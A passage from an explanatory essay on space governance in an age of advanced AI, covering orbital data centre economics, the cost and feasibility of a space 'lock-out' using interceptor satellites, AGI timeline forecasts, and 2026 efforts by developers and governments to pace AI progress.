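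Parrack and Moorhouse think cooling is manageable, though critics often call it impossible in a vacuum. Repairs are a bigger problem because technicians cannot replace failed chips in orbit. To compensate, operators might need about 38% more solar panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years. Slow links between satellites would probably also limit operators to running finished AI models rather than training new ones.

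Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. They could compete on cost within three to five years if SpaceX's large Starship rocket becomes as reusable as its Falcon rockets. But a further sixfold fall in launch costs would take some 20 years at the average rate of decline between the Space Shuttle and the Falcon Heavy. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects space to be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

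The forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy in the meantime, so it does not contradict the lock-out study, which covers the case where it does. The forecast suggests that governments have a few years to agree on sharing the sunniest orbits before anyone has a strong commercial reason to fill them.

### Shutting rivals out by force

A leader could also use force, which Stone and colleagues call hard lock-out. Nearly everything that goes into space has to leave Earth on a rocket, so they consider satellites that would ram rival rockets during launch. They estimate from existing launch and hardware prices that setting up such a system would cost $150–390 billion and running it for 20 years would cost $0.6–1.6 trillion.

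The cost depends mainly on the number of satellites. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so it spends only a few minutes near any one launch site, and a leader needs many satellites to always have one within reach. The 20-year totals are about four times the set-up costs, as one would expect if the leader replaced the whole fleet every five years.

The United States could afford this. It is already planning similar satellites for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, which is estimated to cost about $1.2 trillion in total over 20 years. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls these interceptor satellites the programme's most contentious element. The United States would also be the state most likely to need a way to protect a lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi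 Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in service.

It is unclear whether interceptors would work. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, it has yet to show that any of these systems could stop even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Space launches should be easier to stop in some ways. A cargo rocket leaves from a known site, and a blockade that lets a few through might still slow a rival's industry, whereas one missed warhead can destroy a city. But the cost estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, and a rival could build more of them or launch from ships.

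Rivals could also fight back by launching so many rockets at once that the interceptors ran out, or by destroying the satellites with weapons of their own. The Forethought podcast adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's launch sites. A nuclear power would have good reason to threaten war on Earth, because a satellite that can ram a cargo rocket might also stop a nuclear missile. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a state expecting its rival to gain an effective missile defence may feel pressure to strike first. Because of the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, a leader would then be in the most danger while it was still building the system.

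Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, doubt that a sudden first strike would decide a war in space. They expect the advantage to go to whichever side can keep launching replacements. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States already has weapons in orbit, without saying what kind or how many. If Gilbert and colleagues are right, that head start matters less than factories and launch sites, although a state with nearly all the world's launch capacity would have the advantage by their reasoning too.

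Stone and colleagues give three possible outcomes. They put about 10% on space reflecting the balance of power on Earth. They put about 85% on one state gaining a large lead in space industry that a well-resourced follower could still recover from, with lock-out adding only a little. They put the last 5% on a lock-out that gives one state a decisive strategic advantage. This would require the leader to keep its interceptors effective while AI also improved its rivals' weapons, and to build an industry in space that eventually outgrew everyone else's.

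These percentages are the researchers' opinions, and modest changes in their assumptions would change them a lot. Suppose a decisive lock-out requires four independent conditions. If each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is about 6%. If each has a 70% chance, it is about 24%. The cost figures are firmer because they start from real prices, but they show only what a state could afford to attempt, not whether the attempt would succeed.

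### Six years or twenty-four

The Outer Space Treaty was the quickest of the six treaties on Antarctica, space and the sea, and it took seven years. If a century of technological progress happened in a decade, those seven years would contain seventy years of change at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would think no faster, and parliaments would still meet on their usual timetables.

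AI itself has been improving faster than the two authors assumed. They cited a trend in which the length of machine-learning tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. METR, an organisation that measures this, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, the best models had reached the limit of what METR could measure, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours of human work were unreliable. The trend therefore cannot show how close AI is to completing research projects that take months. It also covers only computer work, not building rockets or mines.

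Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), differ by nearly two decades. In July 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median forecast was 2050 in an expert survey published in June by the Forecasting Research Institute, assuming AGI arrives this century. The survey set a stricter standard for AGI than Metaculus did, which explains part of the gap.

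The earlier date is about six years away, less time than any of the six treaties took. The later one is about 24 years away, long enough for four of them but not for the seabed regime or the Antarctic mining ban. Negotiators would still have some time after either date, because robots and rockets would have to follow.

AI might also speed up agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build a treaty's limits into their automated armies in a way each can verify, or hand enforcement to AI systems that neither controls. AI delegates could also examine each other's secrets, report only whether a deal was acceptable, and erase the rest. That would ease the problem with arms inspections that Coe and Vaynman identified. But a state would have to trust such systems before its rival had used the same technology to pull ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements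 to share power are feasible only before AI takes off.

### Attempts to slow down

Developers and governments began to discuss the pace of AI openly in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, after a summit between their presidents, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

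Evaluators and incident channels help each side see what the other is doing, which matters in every model where restraint depends on quick detection. They don't limit how fast anyone may go or address who may take what in space.

Shulman opposes voluntary pauses by AI companies but sees a stronger case for binding international controls nearer the time of greatest danger. Governments that waited would know more about what they were controlling, but they would have less time to negotiate and would lose the advantages of an early deal.

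Even an agreed slowdown might feel very fast. Rodriguez and Cox describe a July 2026 interview about a plan under which the United States and China would delay the most powerful AI, spread control of it widely and keep each step reversible. Under the plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year". Such a slowdown would give negotiators more time than an uncontrolled race, but far less than they had for the Moon or the seabed.

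A state's willingness to slow down also depends on whether it thinks it could make up the lost ground elsewhere. The Forethought podcast considers whether American dominance in space could compensate for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. If the United States believed it could, it might accept slower AI development but would be reluctant to bargain away its lead in rockets. China would want limits on those rockets first. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut rivals out of space, including orbital interceptors, but refrain from using them. China would have to decide whether to rely on that restraint before the interceptors were in orbit, because afterwards it could do much less if a later president changed course.
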